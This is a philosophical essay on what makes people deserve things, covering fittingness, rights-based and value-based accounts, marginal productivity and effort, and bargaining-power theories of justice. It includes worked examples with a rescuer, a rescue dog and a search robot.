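What someone deserves depends on which attitudes toward them would be fitting, not on the attitudes people actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a terrorist leader who admires a member of his gang for bombing a school. The fitting attitude toward the bomber is contempt, so he wouldn't deserve respect for the bombing even if most of his community admired him too.

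Critics object that this account is circular. Calling contempt a fitting response to the bomber seems very close to saying that he deserves it, so the account may explain desert in terms of desert. Feinberg's essay suggests that one could avoid this by appealing to the attitudes that reasonable people naturally have and the treatment that customarily expresses them. But if all reasonable people must share the attitude, hardly any desert claims will be true. If only some must share it, the same person could both deserve a certain treatment and deserve not to get it.

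Wu's better reply is that fittingness is a much wider idea than desert. Grief at a funeral is fitting though nobody deserves it, and it is fitting to give children presents at Christmas even if they have done nothing to deserve them. Desert is then one kind of fittingness, and saying so is no more circular than saying that red is a kind of colour. Wu still has to explain what distinguishes deserved responses from other fitting ones, and he looks for the answer in what the deserver has done. His account also takes fittingness for granted, but the other accounts do the same with rights and goodness.

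Another objection is that a sick, abandoned child deserves care, even though her illness gives nobody a reason to admire or condemn her. The objection fails if compassion is also an appraising attitude, as it seems to be.

Wu argues that fittingness belongs neither with duties nor with values. It is often too strong to say that we must give people what they deserve, and too weak to say that we merely may. Fitting things also don't always make the world better. Grief is fitting when a relative dies, but it is hard to see how it improves anything. Wu also borrows Selim Berker's argument that goodness has an opposite, badness, with a neutral middle between them, whereas "undeserved" just means "not deserved". Feinberg's polar desert is compatible with this argument. A burglar who deserves prison does more than fail to deserve a reward, but he deserves prison, which is a bad thing, in the same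 sense in which others deserve medals.

A fitting response can still be good, or even a duty. The philosopher C. D. Broad thought that happiness is fitting for the virtuous, and that anyone able to make them happy therefore has a duty to do so. Feit and Kershnar think that deserved welfare is good because it fits the person's values and actions. If they are right, the value-based account depends on fittingness to explain why it is good to have what one deserves.

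There may also be no single explanation for every desert claim. George Sher suggested that different claims depend on different values. Someone who saves a life may deserve a reward because of the value of courage and of human life, while a student may deserve a high grade because of the value of academic achievement. Giving people what they deserve is then a way of properly respecting those values. This fits the variety of things people say they deserve, but it needs an account of which values are relevant to which claims and what respecting them requires. Without one, someone could defend almost any desert claim by citing some value.

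### Rights and values compared

The value-based account easily handles the unlucky man, who is the hardest case for the rights-based account because nobody owes him good luck. If he deserves 20 units of welfare and has 5, the fit formula gives a value of −10, and bringing him up to 20 units would raise that value to 20. But the formula does badly with the taxpayer who is waiting for a refund. If he already has more welfare than he deserves, giving him the money adds no value, yet he seems to deserve it as much as anyone else whose money the government has kept.

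The accounts also differ over waiver, the creditor's power to cancel a debt. If a rescuer turns down a medal, people still think she deserves it, and may even think she deserves it more. This favours the value-based account, since nobody can make an outcome less good just by giving up a claim to it. Apologies are more like debts, because someone who deserves an apology can say "forget it", and it is then less clear that she still deserves one.

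Rights explain enforcement better, since an outcome's being good does not by itself allow anyone to bring it about by force. Wu gives the example of two farmers who need help with the harvest. Last year one of them helped their neighbour Jake with his, and the other refused. Wu thinks that the farmer who helped deserves help now, and that Jake would normally treat him unjustly by helping the other one instead. Still, the deserving farmer can hardly force Jake to help. A good outcome can nevertheless create a duty, so some sceptics go too far when they conclude that theories of justice can ignore desert if it is merely good. If it is best that Jones gets a raise, a consequentialist, who judges acts by the value of their results, will say that Jones's employer ought to give it to him. But this duty need not be owed to Jones, and the theory needs something more to explain why he, rather than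 any passer-by, may complain if he doesn't get the raise.

Goods for some people can also outweigh goods for others, while rights are supposed to resist this. If Amos owned the painkiller, it would be his even if two other people needed it. On Kagan's approach, the number of people helped matters. Suppose the dose could relieve either Amos or two people as careless as Boris, by the same amount each. With a multiplier of 0.8, the two together count for 1.6 and Amos for 1, so it would be better to help them. Many people will find that acceptable for a painkiller that nobody owns, but not for wages that Amos has earned.

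On the other hand, the rights-based account has trouble explaining why Amos should come first when nobody owns the dose. A defender could say that Boris owes Amos priority because he injured him. But suppose lightning struck Amos, and Boris carelessly injured only himself. Boris then owes Amos nothing, yet many people would still help Amos first.

On the rights-based account, punishment has to be a debt that the burglar owes. Defenders of a value-based account can treat reward and punishment alike, but they disagree about whether deserved suffering is good. On the fit formula, it is no better than letting the wrongdoer go free. Hurka thinks punishing a guilty person is positively good, though not as good as punishing an innocent person is bad. Feit and Kershnar think deserved punishment is only the least bad outcome for someone who deserves to suffer.

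They also think it doesn't matter how the suffering comes about. If a criminal escapes the law but a car accident cripples him, and he suffers as much as he deserves, they consider this as good as legal punishment. Many people would say that he still hasn't answered for his crime, and here the idea of a debt seems closer to the truth. Fittingness may explain desert better than either account, because blame can fit a crime even if nobody has a right to it and the wrongdoer's pain doesn't make the world better.

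### Where there is no welfare

All of these formulas need a number for the deserver's welfare. A person whose life is neither good nor bad for her has a welfare of zero. A van has no welfare, so assigning it zero would be a mistake, like recording an average mark of zero for a student who has taken no exams.

Suppose someone decided that a robot without welfare deserved 20 units for its work, and entered its actual welfare as 0. The fit formula would give 0 − 20 = −20. Each hard-working robot would then make the world worse, and a factory full of them would make it much worse. Nothing anyone did for the robots could help, because they have no welfare to raise. It is more sensible to conclude that the formula does not apply to such robots, so it gives their reward no value, not even zero.

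Some philosophers set up the account so that only deserved welfare adds value to the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman whose neighbour accidentally tears up some of her plants. She deserves an apology, but she doesn't care about the yard or the neighbour, so an apology would make no difference to her welfare. On this account, the world is no better if she gets one. Defenders may reply that only moral desert affects the value of a world, and that she doesn't deserve the apology in that sense. Feit and Kershnar similarly allow that a musical score can deserve an Oscar, or a spitting cobra its fearsome reputation, but only in a non-moral sense.

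A value-based account could drop the restriction to well-being and say that it is good that things get what they deserve, even when this doesn't benefit them. Kagan expects that readers who think people deserve something other than well-being could adapt most of what he says. But to apply it to a robot, they would have to say what the robot could have too much or too little of, and why having the right amount would be good. An account based on fittingness avoids this problem, because an attitude can fit its object without benefiting it.

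The paid rescuer can deserve a medal on all of these views. Gratitude is a fitting response to what she did, and a medal is a customary way to express it. If she has less welfare than she deserves and the medal makes her happier, it also makes the world better. If she is already happier than she deserves, the medal has no value on the fit formula, but it is still a fitting reward.

The rescue dog has welfare, so the formulas can apply to it once someone decides what level of welfare it deserves. If desert depends on virtue, finding the survivor probably doesn't raise that level. Feit and Kershnar limit moral desert to responsible agents, but they also think it is good when something with neutral desert has some welfare. Throwing the dog its ball is therefore good even if the find doesn't count as a desert base, and better if it does.

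As far as anyone can tell, the robot has no welfare, so a new battery does not give it anything it deserves in the value-based sense. It may still be fitting to admire the way it found a route through the rubble. Whether the survivor's gratitude to the robot is fitting is more doubtful. It is fitting if gratitude is a response to the benefit alone, but probably not if gratitude is a response to someone's wish to help.

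## Usefulness to others as the ground of desert

The search robot was useful because it went into the rubble and saved someone's life. If usefulness to others makes a thing deserving, the robot deserves something even if it has no rights or welfare.

People who say that the useful deserve more may mean that a person's worth is whatever others would pay for his services, that society does well to reward useful people, or that everyone deserves a return in proportion to what they contribute. Only the third is clearly a theory of desert, but its defenders often rely on facts about prices and incentives, so it helps to discuss those first.

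### Worth as a price

In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness*, Hobbes defined a man's worth as his price, "so much as would be given for the use of his power". The buyer sets this price according to what he needs, however highly the man rates himself. An able general is worth much more in wartime than in peacetime, while a learned and honest judge is worth more in peacetime.

By this definition, dogs, robots and hammers all have worth, because people pay to use them. But Hobbes rightly distinguished price from merit, which he tied to promises. The general's price falls when peace comes, but he doesn't deserve any less for the battles he has already won.

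### Rewards as inducements

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick described what he called the utilitarian interpretation of desert. On this view, to say that a man deserves a reward for a service means that it is expedient to reward him, because he and others will then perform similar services in the expectation of similar rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that Sidgwick may not have held this view himself. He seems to have offered it as the view that a determinist, who thinks that earlier causes fix everything people do, would have to take.

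Sidgwick pointed out that if rewards are inducements, their size should depend not only on how valuable the service is but also on how hard it is to get people to perform it. He believed that common sense already works this way, because people see little merit in actions that most of us are too ready to perform. Miller replies in *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert* that this may be true of praise for heroism but not of rewards in general. Nobody thinks that people deserve lower pay for loving their jobs.

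If human desert consists in the effect of rewards on later behaviour, a dog can deserve a treat in the same sense as a nurse deserves her bonus. Sceptics about canine desert can take McLeod's example, "The dog deserves a treat", as a remark about reinforcement, but on this interpretation, so is the claim that the nurse deserves her bonus.

However, expedient treatment and deserved treatment often differ. In an example from E. F. Carritt, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a very cruel crime becomes common and the police cannot catch any of the criminals. Hanging an innocent man might deter them if everyone thought he was guilty, but he wouldn't deserve to hang. Conversely, suppose a popular man deserves punishment for something his fans will never believe he did. Punishing him might cause so much anger that it would be better to leave him alone.

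Sidgwick's formula covers only rewards for services, so these cases count against extending it to punishment. A utilitarian can add that the truth about the hanging would probably come out and frighten everyone. But then the innocent man's desert would depend on how well officials can keep a secret, which is absurd.

Rewards raise the same problem. Miller observes that we sometimes think we must reward a deed even when nobody could repeat it, and so the reward can't encourage anyone to do so. Sidgwick himself recognised that the ordinary idea of rewarding merit, strictly understood, concerns only the past. Good consequences can be an excellent reason to reward someone, but they don't make her deserve the reward.

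### Paying people what they produce

A theory of contribution does base desert on the past. Economists also have a fairly exact measure of contribution, the marginal product, which is the output a firm would lose without one worker, machine or other input.

In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), the American economist John Bates Clark argued that free competition tends to pay every input its marginal product. Suppose hiring one more carpenter brings in an extra $200 a day. While carpenters earn $150, another workshop can make money by offering $160, and then someone else can offer $170. The bidding stops at about $200, because an employer who pays more than that loses money on the last carpenter.

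Clark thought the same was true of capital, whose owners receive interest. If nothing obstructed competition, he claimed, the system would assign to everyone "what he has specifically produced". He knew that actual wages only tend towards this level, and compared them to waves moving around the surface of the sea. Fiorito and Vatiero have documented that mainstream economists of his day still joined in attacking his moral claim, some vehemently.

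*Spreading the Wealth Around* (Mankiw, 2010) is the best-known modern defence of this idea. Mankiw, a Harvard economist, starts with two policies that utilitarians seem bound to support but almost nobody wants. One would tax away a third of the average American's income and send the money to poor countries. The other would tax tall people more than short people, because taller people tend to earn more. He and Matthew Weinzierl calculated that, under a utilitarian tax, a tall man earning $50,000 should pay about $4,500 more than a short man with the same income.

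Mankiw concludes that most people's moral intuitions are not fundamentally utilitarian. He suggests that people should get what they deserve, and someone who contributes more to society deserves a higher income. This fits some common reactions to wealth. Few people object to the millions that Steven Spielberg and J. K. Rowling have earned, but many are angry about a chief executive who fills the board with his cronies, or a banker whose firm survives only because the government bailed it out.

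If competition pays people their marginal products, and marginal products measure contribution, then a competitive market gives people what they deserve. Mankiw accepts that real markets often fall short. A factory owner whose smoke harms the neighbours earns more than he contributes, so the government should tax the smoke. Scientists who do basic research may contribute more than anyone pays them for, so the government should subsidise their work. The people who benefit most from police and courts, usually those with a lot of property to protect, should pay the most for them. In a later statement quoted in Noahpinion's *I get what you get in ten years, in two days* (2013), Mankiw says that in a competitive economy without public goods or such side effects, the government would not need to change anyone's income.

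He also argues from the freedom to leave. Any group that thinks society rewards its contributions too poorly may go off and trade among themselves. Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved that, as the number of traders becomes large, the only outcomes that give no group a reason to leave are the competitive ones. But the argument assumes that people who leave may take their goods and talents with them. It therefore can't show that they deserved those goods in the first place. (Some philosophers make contribution a condition of belonging to a scheme of justice at all, which is a further claim.)

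### Who made the chairs?

It is harder than it looks to say how much each input has produced. Here is a made-up workshop:

| At work | Chairs a day |
|---|---|
| Four workers, no machine | 40 |
| Four workers and a machine | 60 |
| Three workers and a machine | 45 |

Without the machine, output falls from 60 chairs to 40, so the machine's marginal product is 20 chairs. If one worker stays home, output falls from 60 to 45, so each worker's marginal product is 15. By this measure, the four workers and the machine seem to have produced 4 × 15 + 20 = 80 chairs, but they made only 60.

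The calculation counts 20 chairs twice. A worker makes 10 chairs by hand and 15 with the machine, so five of her 15 depend on the machine. For four workers that comes to 20 chairs, which the calculation credits to both the workers and the machine. Those chairs need both, and the marginal products give no reason to assign them to one or the other.

So the workshop can't pay every input its marginal product. If each worker takes 15 chairs, nothing remains for the machine's owner. If the owner takes 20, each worker gets 10, no more than she could have made by hand. The two sides could settle on any division between these limits, and the result may depend on who can hold out longer. *Just Deserts?*, a reply to Mankiw, argues that differences in bargaining power explain much about earnings in general, and that the theory of marginal productivity encourages people to believe the world is fairer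 than it is.

The double counting disappears under two conditions. The change must be small compared with the whole operation, and production must have constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input exactly doubles the output. Imagine a factory in which 400 workers and 100 machines make 6,000 chairs a day. With constant returns, losing one per cent of everything, or four workers and one machine, costs one per cent of the output, which is 60 chairs. Suppose that losing only the machine costs about 20 chairs, because its crew can share the other 99. Losing only the four workers costs about 40, or 10 each. Now the separate losses add up to the joint loss, and so do the marginal products:

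(400 × 10) + (100 × 20) = 6,000

The general result is Euler's theorem. When returns are constant and marginal products are measured for very small changes, multiplying the quantity of each input by its marginal product and adding the results gives the total output. The sum is more than the output if doubling every input more than doubles the output, and less if it less than doubles it.

Large competitive industries may come close to meeting these conditions. A team of five people usually doesn't, and neither does a surgeon working with the only scanner in the hospital. Sidgwick saw this difficulty without using mathematics, and asked how anyone can compare designing a product with making it, or the scientist who discovers a principle with the inventor who applies it, when different kinds of work combine in one product. People now ask the same question about discoveries they make with the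 help of AI.

### The machine's share and its owner

Even when the calculation works and 2,000 chairs are attributed to the machines, the money from those chairs goes to the machines' owners. Clark wrote of giving every "agent of production" the wealth it creates, but a machine can't own or spend wealth, so in practice people are paid under the theory for what their property does.

The economist Amartya Sen objected to this step in *The Moral Standing of the Market* (1985). A firm can use marginal products to work out how much more it would produce with one more machine when deciding whether to buy one. But marginal products do not show that a particular machine produced a particular part of the output. Even if they did, it would take a further argument to show that the machine's owner produced that part or deserved the money for it.

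Suppose two people each own one of the factory's machines. One went without holidays for ten years to buy hers, and the other inherited his from a grandfather he never visited. Each machine adds 20 chairs a day, so the market pays both owners the same. We can reasonably say that the saver deserves a return, and that the heir contributes too, because he could have kept his machine in a shed. But the saver seems more deserving because of what she gave up, and the usefulness of her machine can't explain that difference.

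Frank Knight had made a wider objection in *The Ethics of Competition* (1923). He argued that people's ability to produce comes from inheritance, luck and effort, probably in that order of importance, and that only effort has ethical weight. He also thought the market value of a service was a poor guide to merit because it depends on demand and scarcity. Even the most vital service earns nothing if everyone offers it, and a trivial performance can earn a fortune if it is rare enough and people will pay to see it.

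Sidgwick had already noticed several odd results of treating market price as the measure of desert. If more chair makers move into town, the price of chairs falls, but the existing chair makers have not become less deserving. Someone who is eager to work tends to bargain badly and so earns less, though his eagerness hardly makes him less deserving. A monopolist can raise his price by providing less, and people with rich customers earn more without doing better work. An important scientific discovery may have no market price, because nobody can tell in advance what use it will be.

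Miller thinks some of these objections count against actual markets but not against the principle. People can ask what everyone would earn in an ideal competitive market, and criticise monopolies and discrimination by that standard. This answers the objection about the monopolist well, but not the one about the chair makers, because their wages would also fall in an ideal market when more of them arrived. Hurka accepts that result. On his view, a contribution is the difference someone's work makes given what everyone else is doing, so a worker contributes less when others could easily replace her. His view is consistent, but it means I can become less deserving, as far as contribution goes, because a stranger has learned my trade.

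Basing desert on usefulness also risks circular reasoning. Bruenig (2013) argues in *A circularity in Just Deserts* that what people contribute depends on existing economic institutions, so their contributions cannot justify those institutions. Copyright, for example, lets a popular novel earn its author millions, but she would earn far less if anyone could print the book. If we measure her contribution by what the book earns her, we can't use it to judge whether copyright is fair.

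Hurka finds a similar circularity in the claim that people deserve their marginal product in money. The only obvious way to value a massage is by what the customer paid for it. But then saying that the masseur earned what he contributed means only that he earned what he earned. Hurka instead measures a contribution by how far it satisfies other people's preferences, whatever they pay. This avoids the circularity but weakens the case for the market, because on this measure people do not deserve more for serving the rich, and heirs do not deserve their bequests.

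### Effort

Knight's remark about effort suggests a rival view, that workers deserve their wages for how hard they try. McLeod sets out the usual argument for it. People deserve wages either for effort or for productivity. They can deserve something only for what they are responsible for, and they are responsible for their efforts but not for how productive those efforts are. So they deserve wages for effort.

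Each step is open to question. Many people doubt that desert always requires responsibility, and temperament and upbringing affect how hard people try. We also may not have to choose between effort and productivity. John Stuart Mill concluded from the conflict between rewarding effort and rewarding skill that only social utility, not justice, could settle the matter. Miller thinks Mill gave up on justice too quickly. The effort that counts is intelligent effort with some prospect of achieving something, and talents contribute nothing until people train and use them, which also takes effort. When the best pupil is not the one who tried hardest, a school can give each of them a prize.

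If effort alone made people deserving, someone who spent an exhausting day counting blades of grass would deserve a good day's pay, though it is hard to see who ought to provide it. Feinberg once proposed that effort matters because pay compensates people for the hardship of working. Hurka objects that if wages should only compensate, justice would require that nobody end up better off for having worked. Most people think doctors should earn more because of their long training, but nobody checks that the extra money only makes up for that training.

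Hurka's own proposal is to multiply:

deserved income = contribution × effort

Hurka counts as effort anything about the work that goes against the worker's preferences, including strain, unpleasantness, years of training and risks to health. The person who counts grass contributes nothing, so he deserves no pay. Hurka also imagines a person whose skin painlessly gives off a pleasant scent. She benefits everyone near her, but she deserves no pay either because she makes no effort. If desert were the sum of contribution and effort, both of them would deserve some pay.

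Multiplying contribution by effort also means that a worker who doubles her contribution with the same effort deserves twice the income. If she deserved $20 an hour before, she now deserves $40. If we added the two instead, and $10 of her original wage was for contribution and $10 for effort, she would now deserve $30.

Hurka thinks economic desert concerns only the proportions between people's incomes, so the formula does not fix an absolute wage. The same job might earn little in a poor country and a lot in a rich one, and both wages can be deserved as long as people in the same economy who contribute equally and work equally hard earn the same. He points to professional sport, where a star whose pay has not changed starts to complain when another team pays an equal player more.

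The weak point is work that people enjoy. If a violinist loves every minute of playing, nothing about it goes against her preferences, and the formula gives her zero. This conflicts with the common view that people with a vocation deserve full pay. Hurka can answer that she spent years practising scales and perhaps gave up other things she could have done with her evenings. That is probably true of any real violinist, but the more the theory depends on such hidden burdens, the less clear it is how anyone could measure them.

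### The hammer

Suppose a carpenter makes four chairs a day with her hammer and one without it. The hammer's marginal product is then three chairs a day. If contributing were enough to deserve something, the hammer would deserve a return for those three chairs.

People say that a good hammer deserves proper care, such as having its handle oiled, but they usually mean that care will keep it useful. On Sidgwick's utilitarian interpretation, the hammer deserves nothing, because no reward can induce it to do anything. A theorist who bases desert on contribution needs another reason to exclude it.

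One could require that the contributor be able to benefit from a reward. This excludes the hammer but still includes people who seem to deserve nothing. A man who sneezes in an alley might, without knowing it, frighten off a mugger around the corner. He has been useful, and he would enjoy a reward, but he doesn't deserve one. Neither does Hurka's fragrant passer-by. So the problem isn't limited to tools, and whatever excludes the hammer should exclude these people too.

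Sidgwick's practical principle was to reward people in proportion to the worth of the services they "intentionally rendered". Miller similarly requires that the contributor meant to bring about the result and did so through her own powers rather than by a freak accident. These requirements exclude the hammer and the man who sneezed, but they do not require a good motive. A carpenter who works only for money still intends to make chairs, and Hurka agrees that greed does not reduce what she deserves.

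Hurka also requires that people choose to make their contributions. He uses this to defend paying talented people for everything they contribute, even though they did not choose their talents. A surgeon's natural dexterity saves nobody until she decides to operate, so her choice determines whether she contributes. A hammer makes no such choice, because someone else always decides whether to use it. The heir chooses to rent out his machine, so if choice were enough, he would deserve the full rent. To deny him that, the theory must also require that the contribution required some sacrifice from him.

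Even if desert also requires intention or hardship, usefulness still matters for wages. If two carpenters choose the same work and find it equally hard, but one makes twice as many sound chairs, most people think she deserves more pay. The person who counts grass chooses his task and suffers for it, but still deserves no pay. Usefulness matters much less for praise and admiration. Someone who digs in the rubble all night and finds nobody may deserve as much admiration as someone who finds a survivor in the first hour.

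People, hammers, rivers and robots can all be useful, so usefulness alone doesn't determine which kinds of things can deserve. That depends on whether the theory also requires intention, choice or cost, and each requirement would draw the line in a different place. A machine that selects among courses of action might meet a very undemanding requirement of choice, but it could meet Hurka's requirement of cost only if it had preferences that something could go against.

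### What the rescuers contributed

The three rescuers saved one life each, so their contributions are equal. If contribution alone made them deserving, they would all deserve the same.

Paid rescuers do not deserve more when the person they save is desperate or rich, so what they could have charged is no guide to what they deserve. A man trapped under concrete would probably promise everything he owns to be free. Sidgwick imagined Croesus, the proverbially rich king, drowning with only one person near enough to help, and thought it would be unfair for that person to demand at least half his wealth for saving him.

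On the view that rewards are inducements, the rescuer deserves a medal if it will encourage her and others to take such risks again. The dog deserves its ball if the ball will make it search well next time. The robot deserves nothing unless its software learns from scores, in which case it might deserve a high score for the find. But that is a reason to train the robot in a certain way, and it has little to do with what people mean when they say that a rescuer deserves her medal.

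Asking whether each meant to help and what each gave up separates the three more plausibly. The paid rescuer meant to save someone and risked her life to do it, so she deserves a reward on every version of the contribution view that adds these conditions. The dog gave something up too if it cut its paws and breathed dust for hours, even if it loves searching. It is less clear whether the dog intended to help anyone or only to find the scent and get the ball, so it is also less clear what it deserves. The robot may have scraped its casing and drained its battery, but it has no preferences, so it gave up nothing. Hurka's formula multiplies contribution by effort, and the robot's effort is zero, so it deserves nothing for saving a life. The engineers who worked late for months to build it have a much better claim.

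## Being able to defend one's claims as the ground of desert

The engineers who built the search robot can ask for a bonus, explain why they have earned it, and resign if they don't get it, but the robot can't do any of these things. According to some theories of justice, this difference matters greatly because we owe something only to those who can defend their claims.

People can defend a claim with power or with standing. Someone with power can make others worse off if they refuse what she wants. Someone with standing has the authority to demand a thing and can give reasons why she should have it. An armed robber has power over his victim but no standing to demand her wallet, while a prisoner whose guards have cheated him of his wages has standing to complain even if he has no power.

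### Creatures too weak to resist

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, the third section of his 1751 *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, imagined a species of rational creatures living among human beings but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment, however badly we treated them. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. The creatures could have no rights or property against us, and would keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

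Hume thought this was plainly our situation with animals. He added that Europeans, because of their great superiority over American Indians, were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards them, and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many nations, he wrote, men had also reduced women to something like slavery. He thought men acting together were always strong enough to keep this up, but that women commonly broke up the alliance through charm and skill, and so came to share men's rights.

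These remarks rest on Hume's general theory that justice exists only because it is useful. People would have no use for property if nature supplied unlimited food and drink, or for fences and contracts if everyone loved their neighbours as themselves. In a shipwreck or a famine, people may take what they need to survive, whoever owns it. Rules of property are useful between these extremes, when goods are fairly scarce and people are fairly selfish. Hume thought they would be useless between us and the weak creatures, because we would never suffer for breaking them.

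But the creatures themselves would find such rules extremely useful. Since Hume's standard is public utility, he has to exclude the creatures from the public. He does so by saying that society presupposes some degree of equality, which comes close to assuming his conclusion.

Hume's remark about the conquest of America is also hard to interpret, because he seems to think the Europeans made a mistake but doesn't say what it was. They may have overestimated their own strength, in which case the Indians had rights because they could still fight back, and would have lost them if the Europeans had had better guns. If the Europeans were wrong for some other reason, rights don't depend on strength.

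### Dividing ten units

A simple bargain can show how much power is worth on this kind of theory. Two parties have to divide 10 units of food. Under the equal-gains rule, each gets what it would have had without an agreement, plus half of whatever the agreement adds. The mathematician John Nash's solution, which is the division that maximizes the product of the two gains, gives the same result when a unit is worth the same to both.

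In Hume's case, the strong party can seize everything without any loss, so without an agreement it has 10 units and the weak party has none. An agreement adds nothing to the total, so the weak party still gets 0.

Now suppose that seizing the food costs the strong party 4 units, perhaps because the weak party can injure some of the attackers. Without an agreement, the strong party has 10 − 4 = 6 units and the weak party still has none. An agreement saves the 4 units that a fight would waste, and each party gets half of them:

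strong party: 6 + 2 = 8

weak party: 0 + 2 = 2

The Nash product is then (8 − 6) × (2 − 0) = 4. A division of 7 and 3 would give only 1 × 3 = 3.

| Cost of seizing the food | Strong party without an agreement | Strong party's share | Weak party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The weak party gets half of what the strong party would lose in robbing it, up to 5 units. Who grew the food makes no difference. If the weak party grew all of it while the strong party slept, the weak party still gets 2 units. If it then builds a wall that raises the strong party's losses from an attack to 8 units, it gets 4, although it has grown no more food.

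### Gauthier's fair starting point

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier developed a modern theory of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that people who care only about their own interests still have reason to accept moral constraints, because they all do better by cooperating. Constraints justified this way protect only those whose cooperation benefits others, and Gauthier accepted that they do not protect animals, the unborn or people born with severe disabilities.

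But he rejected the division of 8 and 2 because he ruled out bargains that start from coercion. Following John Locke, he held that people may not improve their own position by making others worse off than those others would have been in their absence. The strong party therefore can't count the 6 units it could have seized as its starting point. If producing the food takes both parties, each starts from 0 and gets 5. If the weak party grew the food alone, it already has all 10 units and doesn't need to bargain.

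Gauthier argued for this with a story about masters and slaves. The masters spend a lot on guards and whips, so one of them proposes to free the slaves if they promise to go on serving. Both sides would gain, since the masters would save money and the slaves would escape the whip. But once the guards are gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving. Gauthier concluded that rational people will not keep an agreement that only coercion made attractive, so anyone who wants willing partners has to start from a fair position.

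He probably can't reach this conclusion from self-interest alone. If the masters can easily hire the guards again, the former slaves have an excellent reason to keep serving. The example of the ten units of food has the same problem. Suppose the strong party would lose 4 units in seizing them, and the weak party firmly refuses to accept less than its fair share of 5. The strong party can get 5 units by agreeing or a net 6 by attacking, so it attacks, and the weak party ends up with nothing. The refusal works only if the strong party would lose more than 5 units by attacking.

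Self-interest therefore supports a fair start only between parties that are fairly close in power. In ordinary life, people have good reason to be cautious, because nobody knows how strong they will be in ten years and robbing one partner frightens away others. But these reasons don't help creatures that everyone knows will always be weak. To protect them, Gauthier would have to say that coercion is unfair in itself, and his project was to derive fairness without assuming it.

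### Reciprocity as a fair return

Allen Buchanan's essay "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990) discusses theories on which only people who contribute, or could contribute, to cooperation have a claim of justice to share in its benefits. He pointed out two very different reasons for holding such a view. One is self-interest, since we gain nothing by restraining ourselves towards people who can neither help nor harm us. The other is fairness, since people who have contributed should get a fair return, and those who have contributed nothing can't complain if they get nothing.

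If the reason is fairness, power no longer matters. A weak party that grew half the food should have half of it, even if the strong party could take everything unharmed. This is much closer to desert than Gauthier's theory is, but only because the desert base is now contribution rather than the ability to defend one's share.

Buchanan objected that both versions leave out people who can't contribute. He contrasted them with a subject-centred view, on which at least some claims depend on facts about the person, such as her needs, and not on her ability to help or harm others. He also argued that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how a society organises its work. A man who can't learn to read may be as productive as anyone in a farming village but almost unemployable in a city of offices. Choosing one form of cooperation over another can therefore be unfair to the people it shuts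 out, and a theory that considers only those already taking part can't explain why.

### The authority to make demands

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the fullest account of standing in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). He considers what you might say to a man who is standing on your foot. You could point out that you are in pain and that it would be better if you weren't. That gives him a reason to move, but it gives everyone else a reason to help you too, and he is just the person best placed to help. Or you could demand that he get off your foot because he has no right to be there. This reason is addressed to him, and it depends on your authority to make the demand and on his being accountable to you.

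On Darwall's view, this authority doesn't depend on strength. A robber who says "your money or your life" gives his victim a reason to hand over her wallet, but she doesn't wrong him if she runs away. To hold someone accountable, I have to assume that he can recognise my demand as legitimate and act on it for that reason. Darwall argues that people who make moral demands on each other therefore treat each other as equals, with the same basic authority to make such demands.

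The person whose foot the man is standing on can complain, ask for compensation or forgive him. Other people can't forgive him on her behalf, but Darwall thinks that anyone, as a representative of the moral community, may blame him. This allows claims on behalf of those who can't speak for themselves. Darwall suggests that trustees might demand certain treatment, and perhaps even compensation, for infants and animals.

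Feinberg, whose account of claiming is important for the rights-based view, held that only something with interests can have a representative. A guardian can claim an inheritance on a baby's behalf because the money will benefit the baby. If Feinberg is right, the baby has a claim because it has interests, and it doesn't need to be able to defend that claim itself. If claimants had to speak for themselves, the baby would have no claim to its inheritance until it learned to talk.

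### Infants, the disabled and the conquered

Theories based on power can offer some reason why most infants deserve things, since their parents will fight for them and in twenty years they will be able to help or harm the people now deciding how to treat them. But an orphan with a fatal illness has no parents to defend her and won't live long enough to gain that power. An adult with a severe lifelong disability may have a devoted family, but the power belongs to the family, so under these theories a similarly disabled adult without relatives would have no claim to anything.

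Conquered peoples are the worst case for these theories. Under these theories, they can claim only as much as their rulers would lose in a revolt, so they can claim less as the conquest becomes more complete. A ruler could even stop being unjust to them by confiscating their weapons. On Darwall's account, conquest doesn't reduce what they can claim, because a disarmed people can still make demands and their rulers can still understand them.

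In "Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable" (2011), Peter Vanderschraaf argues that a theory of justice as mutual advantage can include the vulnerable, because it doesn't have to require everyone who benefits to contribute. He uses repeated games, in which people can respond to how others behaved in earlier rounds.

For example, suppose each able villager needs help once a year, and getting it is worth 5 units to her. Every year she also has to help one able neighbour and one vulnerable neighbour who can never repay her, and she loses 1 unit each time. If she refuses either of them, nobody will help her again. Following the rule brings her 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 units a year. If she turned away the vulnerable neighbour, she would save 1 unit once and lose 3 units every year afterwards, so even a completely selfish villager will help.

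Vanderschraaf thinks rules like this might even cover some non-human animals. This answers the charge that theories of mutual advantage must exclude the weak, but it shows only that such theories can include them. If the villagers dropped the vulnerable from the rule, each able villager would get 5 − 1 = 4 units a year. That arrangement would be just as stable, and purely self-interested villagers would prefer it. The theory doesn't explain why the vulnerable would have a complaint if the others agreed to drop them.

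### Prudence and desert

Even where these theories give acceptable results, they may not be theories of desert. The weak party in the example gets 2 units because a fight would use up a lot of resources. That makes it prudent to let the weak party have them, but it doesn't show that the weak party deserves 2 units rather than none or all 10.

Hume considered a rule that would give the largest possessions to the most virtuous people. He thought a perfectly wise ruler of the universe might adopt it, but argued that among human beings it would destroy society, because merit is hard to see and everyone overrates their own. He wanted the law to protect what people make by their own work, but his reason was that this encourages them to work hard.

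A defender could reply that once people have agreed on rules, anyone who follows them deserves the benefits they specify. This makes the theory a version of the rights-based account, with the same difficulties about unjust rules. Power then explains why the rules exist and why they favour some people, but people deserve the benefits because they followed the rules.

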